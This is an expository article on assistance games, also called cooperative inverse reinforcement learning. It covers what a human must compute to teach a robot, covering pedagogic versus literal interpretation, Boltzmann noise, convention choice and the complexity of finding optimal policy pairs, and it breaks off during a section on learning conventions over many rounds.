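# What assistance games require the human to compute, and what happens when people fall short

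## Assistance games and the human they assume

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a goal that only the person knows. The machine, which the literature calls a robot even if it has no body, receives the same reward as the person, so it does well only by finding out what the person wants and helping with it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its other name, usually shortened to CIRL. The paper presents the model as a precise statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what people value when people are bad at writing that down.

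The name refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in relying on it to make a robot helpful. First, a robot that watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of earning reward for the human. The second flaw is more serious. The technique assumes that the person does the task efficiently, and someone making coffee efficiently never stops to show the robot where the spare supplies are. An assistance game therefore makes the human a player who can choose to teach. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also credits a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues with the idea of assistance games, but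 that earlier model treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings, with no reason to teach.

### Two cooks and one recipe

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses a cooking example. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the human cannot tell it. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise.

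The robot can safely start with bread, since both recipes need it. If the human starts with meat, that is good cooking, but the robot learns nothing about which meal the human wants and has to guess in the second round. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, works through a better rule, in which the human starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. A robot that knows the rule can finish either meal in two rounds instead of three. The order would make no difference to someone cooking alone, so the whole gain comes from what the robot can infer from the human's first ingredient.

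Formally, the game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state is the number of units of each ingredient already prepared.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of moving to state s′ after both have acted in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, fixes what the human wants; here it is the recipe.
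- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players share.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior: a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters that both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Play starts with a draw from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. In every round both players see the state and act, and each sees what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ can use θ and the whole history of states and actions, while the robot's policy πᴿ can use only the history. (The robot earns the reward without getting to look at it; otherwise it could read the recipe off the score.) The value of a pair of policies is the discounted reward the two can expect:

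J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

An optimal policy pair maximizes J. A best response is a policy that maximizes J while the other player's policy stays fixed, and two policies that are best responses to each other form an equilibrium. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because neither player can raise J above its maximum by changing policy, but not every equilibrium is optimal.

The 2016 version has both players act at once, but later papers vary the order. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), the human sees the robot's action before acting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot replies. The order changes what the human has to anticipate, because a human who moves first faces a reply in the same round from a robot whose beliefs that move has just changed.

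### What the robot believes, and whom it thinks it is watching

The robot keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

The robot's new probability for a goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a human with that goal would have done what this human did. To compute that chance, the robot has to assume a policy for the human, and the same action can point to different goals under different assumptions.

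In the kitchen example, suppose the robot starts at even odds between sandwich and soup, then sees the human prepare bread. If the robot assumes the human is a solitary cook who picks at random among the useful ingredients, the chance of picking bread is 1 in 2 for a sandwich and 1 in 3 for soup, so the probability of a sandwich rises to 60%. If it assumes the human is following the teaching rule, the probability rises to 100%. But if the human is in fact a solitary cook who wants soup and happened to pick bread first, the robot that assumed the teaching rule is certain of the wrong answer. Its human model is misspecified, meaning that people don't choose the way it assumes they do.

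Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give names to these parts. A literal human acts as if alone and ignores what the robot will infer, and a literal robot interprets every action as coming from such a human. A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they will teach the robot. A pragmatic robot expects that, and interprets actions accordingly, much as a listener asks why a speaker chose those words and not others. (Milli and Dragan call this robot pedagogic as well; "pragmatic" is the commoner term.)

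"Pedagogic" describes two different kinds of human, though. Milli and Dragan, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, use it for a human who teaches a literal robot, which is a simple learner. The pragmatic robot then responds to that human. Further levels of reasoning are possible, but they stop there. Fisac and colleagues instead solve for a fixed point, at which the human teaches the pragmatic robot itself, taking into account that it is reasoning about them, and the robot's model of the human is correct.

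In either case the human needs some idea of the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the formalism makes this possible because both players know the prior and see the actions, so either can apply Bayes' rule for any particular human policy. A real person may not be able to do this. Fisac and colleagues suppose that people estimate the robot's belief from its behavior, and they treat errors in that estimate as noise in the human's choices.

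### Noise and limits

The usual way to model such noise is to make the human Boltzmann-rational. The probability of an action then grows exponentially with its value Q(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

At β = 0 the human picks at random, and as β grows the human comes closer to always picking the best action. If one of two actions is better by one unit of value, the human takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% of the time at β = 5. For a literal human, Q(a) is the value of the action to someone working alone, while for a pedagogic human it also includes the value of what the robot will do after seeing the action. A robot's designer therefore has to determine separately how noisy people are and whether they teach.

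Bounded rationality is the broader idea that limited time, memory or computing power keeps people from finding the best choice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use a version of it that leads back to the Boltzmann formula. Let q(a) be the probability that a person would take action a by default, with no effort, and let U(a) be the action's utility. The person settles on the probabilities p(a) that maximise

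Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person departs from the default and represents the effort of thinking. A larger κ gives that effort less weight. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives p(a) ∝ q(a) · exp(κ · U(a)). When the default is to pick uniformly at random, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = κ.

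Boltzmann noise can be justified as the best use of limited effort, but it captures only some human limits. The formula uses the correct utility of each action, so the human errs only when choosing between actions. A pedagogic Boltzmann human, for example, has already worked out how the robot will react to every available action. Someone who failed to do that calculation, or who lost track of what the robot had seen, would make different kinds of mistakes.

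### What the 2016 paper proved, and on what condition

The main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduces the two-player game to a planning problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". For any pair of policies in the game, some plan for the coordinator earns the same reward. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. In a POMDP, a belief about the hidden part contains everything from the past that matters for acting well. It follows that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief, except that the human's policy also uses θ, as Hadfield-Menell's thesis spells out. Later work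 builds on this corollary. The reduction makes the problem much smaller than a general game of this type, though still hard.

The corollary in the 2016 paper allows the human's optimal policy to depend on the robot's belief as well as on the state and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the paper for a stronger claim, that some optimal human policy needs only the state and θ, and they model the human that way. A small example shows why the stronger claim fails. Suppose the robot must open one of four boxes, and the human can signal only by pressing one of two buttons, twice, with no other effect on the world. Two presses can identify any box, but only if the second press can differ from the first. The state and θ are the same for both presses, and only the robot's belief changes between them, so a human who ignores that belief cannot reliably tell the robot which box to open.

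The paper's other result is about apprenticeship games, in which the human acts first while the robot watches, and the robot then works alone. Let πᴱ be the policy of an expert who takes the most rewarding action without considering what the robot will learn from it. The robot's best response to πᴱ is to infer the reward by inverse reinforcement learning and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human's best response to that robot is not always πᴱ, so the human can sometimes do better by departing from expert behaviour, even when the robot expects it. Their proof is a single counterexample, a game about making paperclips and staples, so it doesn't show how common such games are.

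In the same paper's simulation, a program played the human and steered a robot around a grid to demonstrate each of 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Regret measured the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. According to the thesis, replacing expert demonstrations with teaching ones cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. Because the human was simulated, these results measure how much good teaching helps the robot and are not evidence that people teach this way, although the paper predicts that experienced users will.

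Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state a condition that applies to all of the optimality results. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human learns θ. The coordinator in the proof chooses both policies, but in their conclusion they call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality". A designer can write the robot's policy but not the human's.

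This matters more because two sensible players may not find the optimal pair by themselves. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red works perfectly, and so does pressing red for blue, provided both players have the same convention in mind. If they don't, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. Players can also settle on a bad equilibrium. In a case from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the robot needs to know whether the human likes or dislikes lava, but the demonstration takes place where there is no lava. The human picks at random among several equally good routes, so the robot learns nothing from the choice. As long as the robot ignores the route, the human has no reason to choose it with care. Each is responding as well as possible to the other, but both would do better if one route meant "likes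 lava" and another meant "dislikes lava".

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats coordination as a challenge separate from computation. The human must also be rational, since Malik and colleagues note that the robot policy produced by the 2016 reduction is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action.

What would a person have to compute to play the human's half of an optimal pair? If the person cannot compute it, what will the robot wrongly conclude about what they want?

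Researchers disagree about what the robot should assume about people. Fisac and colleagues argue that it should expect people to teach it, because they already teach and interpret one another with some skill. Milli and Dragan argue that it should interpret people literally, because mistaking a literal human for a teacher does more damage than the reverse mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues fit the robot's human model to recordings of what people do, then train the robot as a best response to that model. The most sceptical position is that no model of the human will suffice, because a limited person's choices do not determine what that person values. Milli and Dragan come close to this view when they warn that designers may be trading the problem of specifying an objective for the equally hard problem of specifying a human.

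## What the human must compute to play the optimal policy

A person who wanted to play the human's half of an optimal policy pair by calculation would have to:

1. know the robot's prior over Θ, and the human policy that the robot assumes when it interprets an action;
2. track the robot's belief, by repeating its Bayesian update after every action;
3. predict, for each action now available, what the robot would believe after seeing it and how it would reply;
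4. value the future that each reply leads to, under the true θ;
5. settle on the same convention as the robot, if several would work.

This computation is manageable in the two-recipe kitchen. Suppose the cook wants soup and the robot interprets the cook's actions as if the cook were working alone. Starting with bread or meat would make a sandwich seem more likely. Tomatoes would rule out a sandwich, because the sandwich recipe doesn't use them, so the cook should start with tomatoes. But to work that out, the cook has to consider what someone making a sandwich would do, which making soup does not otherwise require.

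Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write out the calculation for a human who moves first and teaches a literal robot. The value of action aᴴ to that human is

Q(s, b, aᴴ; θ) = E[ Qᴼ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) ]

The average is over the replies aᴿ that the robot might make once it has seen aᴴ and updated its belief b. Qᴼ is the value of the two actions if the robot learned θ straight after this round. This assumption spares the human from planning any further teaching, but it is exact only in some games. The robot judges aᴴ by how likely a solitary expert would be to choose it under each θ, so the human still has to solve the solitary task for every θ in Θ, including the goals they don't have.

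Fisac and colleagues don't assume that the robot will know θ after one round. In their model, the value of an action depends on the robot's later beliefs and responses, and on the human's own later actions, which come from the same Boltzmann-noisy policy. The human therefore has to account for their own future mistakes.

### Why the goals a person doesn't have still matter

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so its new belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal.

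Waiting is the clearest example of an action whose meaning depends on what the human would have done with a different goal. In a solution that Malik and colleagues computed for the kitchen game, the robot starts with meat, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich waits. The robot can infer from waiting that the human wants a sandwich only because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. In a similar game from Fisac and colleagues, the choice is between soup and salad. The human waits on the second turn, and the robot concludes that the goal is soup because someone making salad would have added spinach.

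This makes the human's problem circular. If the human wants soup, the best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. That interpretation depends on what the human would do if they wanted a sandwich, which in turn depends on how the robot interprets actions. The human therefore has to work out the best actions for all possible goals together.

The circle can also be described as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The robot needs a belief about the human's goal. To predict the robot, the human needs a belief about that belief. The robot then needs a belief about what the human thinks it believes, and so on. Fisac and colleagues point out that the 2016 reduction to a POMDP avoids this regress only if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts.

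Because people and robots usually have no chance to do so, Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point instead. Someone who could go straight to the fixed point would not have to work through the hierarchy. Fisac and colleagues believe that people are good at finding such points, based on research into how people teach one another. If this is right, people find by habit or intuition the fixed point that a planner has to search for.

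### Counting decision rules

Because of the circularity, a planner looking for the optimal pair has to try out decision rules rather than individual human actions. Each rule assigns an action to every θ, for example "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup." With |Aᴴ| human actions and |Θ| reward parameters, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules.

In the kitchen, the human has four actions (three ingredients, or nothing) and there are two recipes, so there are 4² = 16 decision rules. The coordinator in the 2016 reduction pairs each rule with one of the robot's four actions, which gives it 16 × 4 = 64 options in every round. (Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the total as 32, an arithmetic slip.) With ten recipes there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 decision rules, and with twenty, more than a trillion. These are the options for one round at one belief, and a complete plan needs a choice for every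 belief the robot might reach.

The growth affects even small problems. Malik and colleagues ran a standard exact solver on a kitchen with two ingredients, which gives the human three actions. The solver took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four, it ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine before finding an answer. Those three problems have only 9, 27 and 81 decision rules, but the computation that exact POMDP methods need also grows exponentially with the number of rules. The same paper gives planners a way to avoid listing the rules, by working out the human's best action from the robot's plan.

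These counts describe a brute-force search. People may reach a good rule by other means, so the counts don't measure what a person actually computes. They do show that the optimal policy is a plan for every goal at once, so a person who thinks only about the goal they have is solving a different problem.

### Replying to a robot and agreeing with one

The job is much smaller if the robot's policy is fixed and the human knows it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version of the game in which each round has one human action and one reply. If the robot answers action aᴴ with πᴿ(aᴴ), the human's best response is simply the action that maximises

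r(aᴴ, πᴿ(aᴴ); θ)

With four actions, the human compares four numbers and does not need to consider the other values of θ, because whoever designed or trained the robot has already decided how it will reply to each action.

Choosing both policies together for a single round means choosing among M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) possible pairs, where M_H is the number of human actions, M_A the number of robot actions and N the number of goals. With four actions each and two goals, there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs. With ten goals, there are about 268 million.

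In a longer game, finding the best response can be hard even when the robot's policy is fixed, because each human action changes the robot's belief and therefore its later actions. The human has to plan over world states and robot beliefs together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a computational challenge.

The human also needs some way to learn the robot's policy. A designer could explain it, or the person could learn it from practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offer a third arrangement for players who meet repeatedly. The human computes a good pair of policies, plays the human half, and rarely changes it, while the robot tries out replies and learns which ones earn the most reward. This solves the coordination problem by giving the joint computation to the human, but if the human is a person with limited time, it would be better for the robot to do it. The robot must also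 see the reward after each round, which it never does in the standard assistance game.

### Paperclips and staples

The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used as their counterexample to expert demonstration is small enough to solve by hand. Each player acts once, the human first. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples earn

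θp + (1 − θ)q

At the start, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot needs only the mean of its belief, m, to choose its action. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for making staples, 90m for making paperclips, and 50 for making 50 of each. So the robot makes staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

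An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three actions are worth the same, and the expert in the paper makes one of each. A robot that expects the human to act this way and sees two staples infers that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Likewise, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

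A human who can predict these replies is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Robot replies with | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

With θ = 0.49, the expert chooses two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes one of each, the robot's response is worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the total is 4.08 higher.

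By the table's values, making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). So the human's best response is to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, two paperclips when it is above 51/92, and one of each in between, whereas the expert makes one of each only at a single value of θ.

A robot that expects this new policy will change its beliefs but not its replies. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers a mean θ of 41/184, about 0.22, and still makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ lies between the thresholds, with a mean of 0.5, and still makes 50 of each. Since the robot's replies stay the same, the human has no reason to change policy again, and the two policies are in equilibrium.

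Teaching adds little in this game. The average reward over all values of θ is 69.27 in equilibrium and 69.00 when the expert is paired with a literal robot. Only a human with θ between the thresholds acts differently from the expert, and gains at most 5 by doing so. If the robot ignored the human and made 50 of each, the average would be 51.5. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the robot learning from the human's choice, rather than from the human choosing with the robot in mind.

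### A literal human in the same game

Suppose that the robot expects the human to follow the equilibrium policy, but the human is literal, with θ = 0.49. The human makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. The robot concludes that θ lies below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. A literal robot would conclude from the same action that θ lies below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25.

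Both means are far from 0.49, but the robot that expected teaching has made a more serious mistake. The literal robot still considers 0.49 possible. The robot that expected teaching has ruled it out, reasoning that a human with that θ would have made one of each. No later evidence can correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the new evidence and the old probability is zero. (If the robot had allowed for some noise in the human's choices, 0.49 would have become unlikely instead of impossible.)

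In the game itself this makes no difference, since either robot makes 90 staples and the total is 46.92. It could matter for what the robot did next. Suppose the robot unexpectedly got the chance to make either 24 staples or 76 paperclips, numbers chosen here so that the break-even point falls between the two robots' estimates. The robot that expected teaching would make the staples, worth 12.24 to this human, while the literal robot would make the paperclips, worth 37.24.

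The opposite mismatch does less harm at this value of θ. If a human with θ = 0.49 teaches by making one of each, a literal robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. This also rules out the true value, but the robot's estimate is off by only 0.01.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that expected this policy would infer from two staples that θ has a mean of 1/6. The same action therefore leads to an estimate of 0.17, 0.22 or 0.25, depending on which of the three policies the robot expects.

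### Choosing the same convention

So far, two staples have meant that the human prefers staples, but the opposite convention also works. Suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 staples, and to two staples by making 90 paperclips. A human who knows this and prefers staples will make two paperclips, and the robot will correctly infer that preference. The human's thresholds are now 39/88 and 49/88, and the two policies are in equilibrium. They earn 68.28 on average, about 1 less than the equilibrium with the natural convention, because only the human's own two items are of the wrong kind.

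In this game, agreeing on a convention matters far more than teaching well within one. If the human follows the natural convention and the robot follows the reversed one, the average falls to 24.8, less than half of the 51.5 they would get if the robot ignored the human. A person could do the other four computations correctly and still get this result, because neither convention is a miscalculation.

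Few people would choose the reversed convention for staples. Fisac and colleagues make the same observation about their red and blue buttons and expect people to settle on the convention that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. This is plausible when an action resembles its meaning. A robot's designer can then build in the obvious reading and expect most people to choose it too.

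It is less help when no convention stands out. The kitchen has two conventions that finish either meal in two rounds. Preparing tomatoes means soup in both, but a sandwich is signaled by preparing bread in one and by waiting in the other. Waiting doesn't delay the meal, because a sandwich needs only three units and two players have four actions in two rounds. If the human prepares bread when the robot expects either tomatoes or waiting, the robot sees an action to which it assigned zero probability under both recipes. Bayes' rule is then undefined, and what the robot does next depends on how its programmers handled that case.

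In a more extreme example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the robot helps a human choose among options with unknown payoffs while the human is still learning which is best. The two can do as well as possible if the human treats every action purely as a message, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those messages differently from how the human encoded them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get their fastest learning guarantee by having the players agree beforehand on a code that turns sequences of human actions into robot policies. Whether players can learn as fast without that agreement is an open question.

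### A shortcut for teaching by demonstration

The paperclip game has so few policies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could check them all. For larger problems, they devised a way to approximate the human's best response to a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning, when the reward is a sum of features weighted by θ. A feature might be closeness to a particular spot on a map.

The shortcut relies on a fact about this kind of reward: any two policies that produce the same expected feature totals have the same value. A robot that assumes an expert demonstrator will therefore try to reproduce the feature totals it saw. So the human should show it the right totals. The procedure is to calculate φ_θ, the totals that the robot would expect on average from a human with the true θ, and then to choose the path τ that maximises

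φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward the human collects along the path. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for showing the robot misleading totals. The ideal penalty would be the reward the robot later loses by learning the wrong θ, but this takes too long to compute, so the formula uses the squared distance instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the shortcut to generate the teaching demonstrations in their grid experiment. The human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random place and steered itself. In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The teaching demonstration visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map was much more accurate as a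 result.

How much teaching helped depended on the measure. With three features, teaching cut the average distance between the inferred reward and the true one from 9.7 to 1.0. With ten features, the distance fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, but the robot's regret still fell by almost three quarters. The robot apparently learned enough to act well while remaining wrong about much of what the human valued. That is good enough for navigating the same map, but it would be a weak basis for trusting the robot in a new environment.

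Even with the shortcut, the human has a lot to compute. They no longer have to follow the robot's belief from step to step, but they must know which features the robot uses, estimate the average feature totals over all the paths it might expect, and then find a single path that comes close to those averages. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, suggest that for complicated robot tasks people may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than to teach optimally, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

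How much a human can teach the robot also depends on how competent the robot assumes the human is. In the experiment, a parameter λ set how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, as β does in the Boltzmann model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ and found that, when the human taught by the shortcut, regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When λ is zero, the robot assumes that the human moves at random, so it learns nothing from any path. When λ is very high, it expects only the best path for each reward function. Many reward functions share the same best path, so the human cannot show the robot which of them is the true one. The literal robot in the paperclip game has the same problem because it expects two staples from everyone with θ below 0.5. A designer who sets λ or β to match how often people make mistakes therefore also determines, perhaps unintentionally,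 how much those people can teach the robot.

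## How hard the computation is, and when it is easy

A computer solves the kitchen game with two recipes in seconds, but that is no guide to a game with twenty. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, looks at how the work grows as problems get larger. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as "Can these two players expect to earn at least 10?", and groups them by what the hardest cases require. Four groups matter here:

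- P: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time. The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Sudoku on ever larger grids is an example.
- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program that works out whether a player can force a win within n moves can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory.
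- NEXP: a proposed solution may be exponentially long, so even checking it can take exponential time.

Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and NEXP-complete problems provably have none.

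### From two planners to one

Planning gets harder as the people or machines involved see less. For a single planner who sees the whole state of the world, finding the best policy is P-complete. If part of the state is hidden, so that the problem is a POMDP, it is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more players who share a reward but see different things, it is NEXP-complete. Exact algorithms for that last problem probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. (All three results are for games with fewer rounds than states.)

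The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two players sees one square of a grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other player sees. They lose a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one valid tiling. To be sure of never losing a point, the players need the same complete tiling in mind, and the grid can have exponentially more squares than the game's description has symbols.

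An assistance game avoids this because only θ is private and it never changes. The coordinator in the 2016 reduction therefore has to track only the |S| · |Θ| combinations of world state and goal, instead of everything each player might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the saving as exponential.

Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so the reduction does not make assistance games tractable in general. The coordinator also has to choose among exponentially many decision rules. This increases running time more than memory use, because a planner can try the rules one by one, so an assistance game with a modest number of rounds stays within PSPACE. Malik and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids listing the rules, but the robot still has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold.

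Some of the difficulty remains even if the human does no strategic thinking. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the human follows a fixed policy that the robot knows, and that only the goal is hidden. Finding the robot's best policy is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. But the proof uses games that Fern and colleagues call "quite pathological". In these games, the human tosses a coin at every turn, whatever the goal, so the robot learns practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

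They then restricted the problem to something more like ordinary help. The human is competent alone, always accepts help that suits the goal, and loses nothing if the robot offers the wrong help. The robot can then offer whatever seems most likely to be useful at the moment. On average, it earns less than a robot that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to teach the robot. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is three bits, so the robot misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the task.

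### Shared payoffs do not make a game easy

Finding the best plan can be hard even when two players want the same thing. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) studies about the simplest such case, in which the state of the world is random, each player sees something about it, and each acts once. Deciding whether the players can expect a given payoff is NP-complete, and so is finding a plan within a fixed fraction of the best one.

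Chu and Halpern proved this by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three options, and satisfying any one of them makes the clause true. In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its options. The first player sees only the variable in that option and declares it true or false. The second player sees only the clause and picks the option that should satisfy it. The players can earn the maximum only if the first player's declarations solve the puzzle. The first player has two actions and the second has three. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) traces a similar result, with the same small numbers of actions, back to work published in 1982.

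The problem would be easy without the chance move, because the players could look through the outcomes and aim for the best one. The search would also be trivial if the players already had a table of the payoff of every joint policy, but that table can be exponentially larger than the game. Shared interests help here, because when interests differ, even with the table it is NP-hard to tell whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists (one where no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other), according to *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*.

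Chu and Halpern's players act without seeing each other's moves. In an assistance game, the robot watches the human before it replies, and it has no private information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed in July 2026 that these two features are not enough to make the problem easy.

### Six tools, three boxes, two signals

Suppose someone needs one of six tools, all equally likely, and a robot can fetch one of three boxes. Box A holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, box B holds 1, 2 and 5, and box C holds 3, 4 and 6. The person cannot name the tool and can signal only with a whistle or a clap, neither of which has any other effect. Both players earn 1 if the robot fetches a box containing the right tool and 0 if it doesn't.

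A greedy method, which assigns the most useful box first, can miss the best convention. If a whistle means box A, it covers four tools, and the clap can add either tool 5 or tool 6, so the convention serves five of the six needs. The best convention serves all six by using a whistle for box B and a clap for box C.

Two players who have settled on the greedy convention may keep using it. Suppose a whistle brings box A, a clap brings box B, and the person claps only for tool 5. No signal will get the person tool 6. If the robot started answering whistles with box C but the person changed nothing, the pair would gain tool 6 but lose tools 1 and 2. The convention is therefore an equilibrium, though not optimal.

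This game is a version of maximum coverage, a standard problem that gives a list of sets and a number k and asks for the k sets that together cover the most elements. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues translate any such problem into an assistance game by making each element a preference, each set a robot action, and k the number of human signals. The best expected reward in the game equals the largest share of the elements that k sets can cover.

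Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. By the translation, it is also NP-hard to find a pair of policies that guarantees more than that share of the optimal reward in every assistance game. This holds even for a single round, with rewards of only 0 or 1, signals that don't reduce the reward, and players who may randomise.

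The greedy method explains where the number comes from. With k signals, at least one set in the best choice must cover 1/k or more of the gap between the current coverage and the best. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of it remains. That is a quarter when there are two signals, so the greedy convention for the toolboxes was bound to achieve at least 75% of the optimum, and in fact achieves 83%. As the number of signals grows, the remainder rises towards 1/e, about 37%. Feige's theorem means that no polynomial-time method can promise more in every case (if P and NP differ), although a method may do much better in a particular game.

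When the human's action also does part of the work, as in the kitchen, the same share is still within reach. The central planner only has to choose one robot reply for each human action, because the human's best response follows from the replies. If S is the resulting set of action pairs, a human with preference θ can obtain

V(S; θ) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), taken over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S

Adding a pair to S helps less the more pairs S already contains, much as a third box adds less once two boxes cover most of the tools. A function with this property is called submodular. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use submodularity to design an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and reaches the 1 − 1/e share. It first lets the planner choose fractions of replies, which is an easier problem, and then randomly rounds the fractions to whole replies.

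Either player's policy is easy to compute once the other's is fixed. A human who knows how the robot will reply only has to compare the available actions. A robot that knows the human's policy can compute its best reply to each action in polynomial time, by averaging over the preferences that would have led the human to take that action. So in a one-round game, the only hard part is choosing the convention.

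### Learning a convention over many rounds

The main theorems in the same paper are about two players who have to find a convention as they go. They play T rounds of one action and one reply, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the human's preference θ may change from round to round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

Regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

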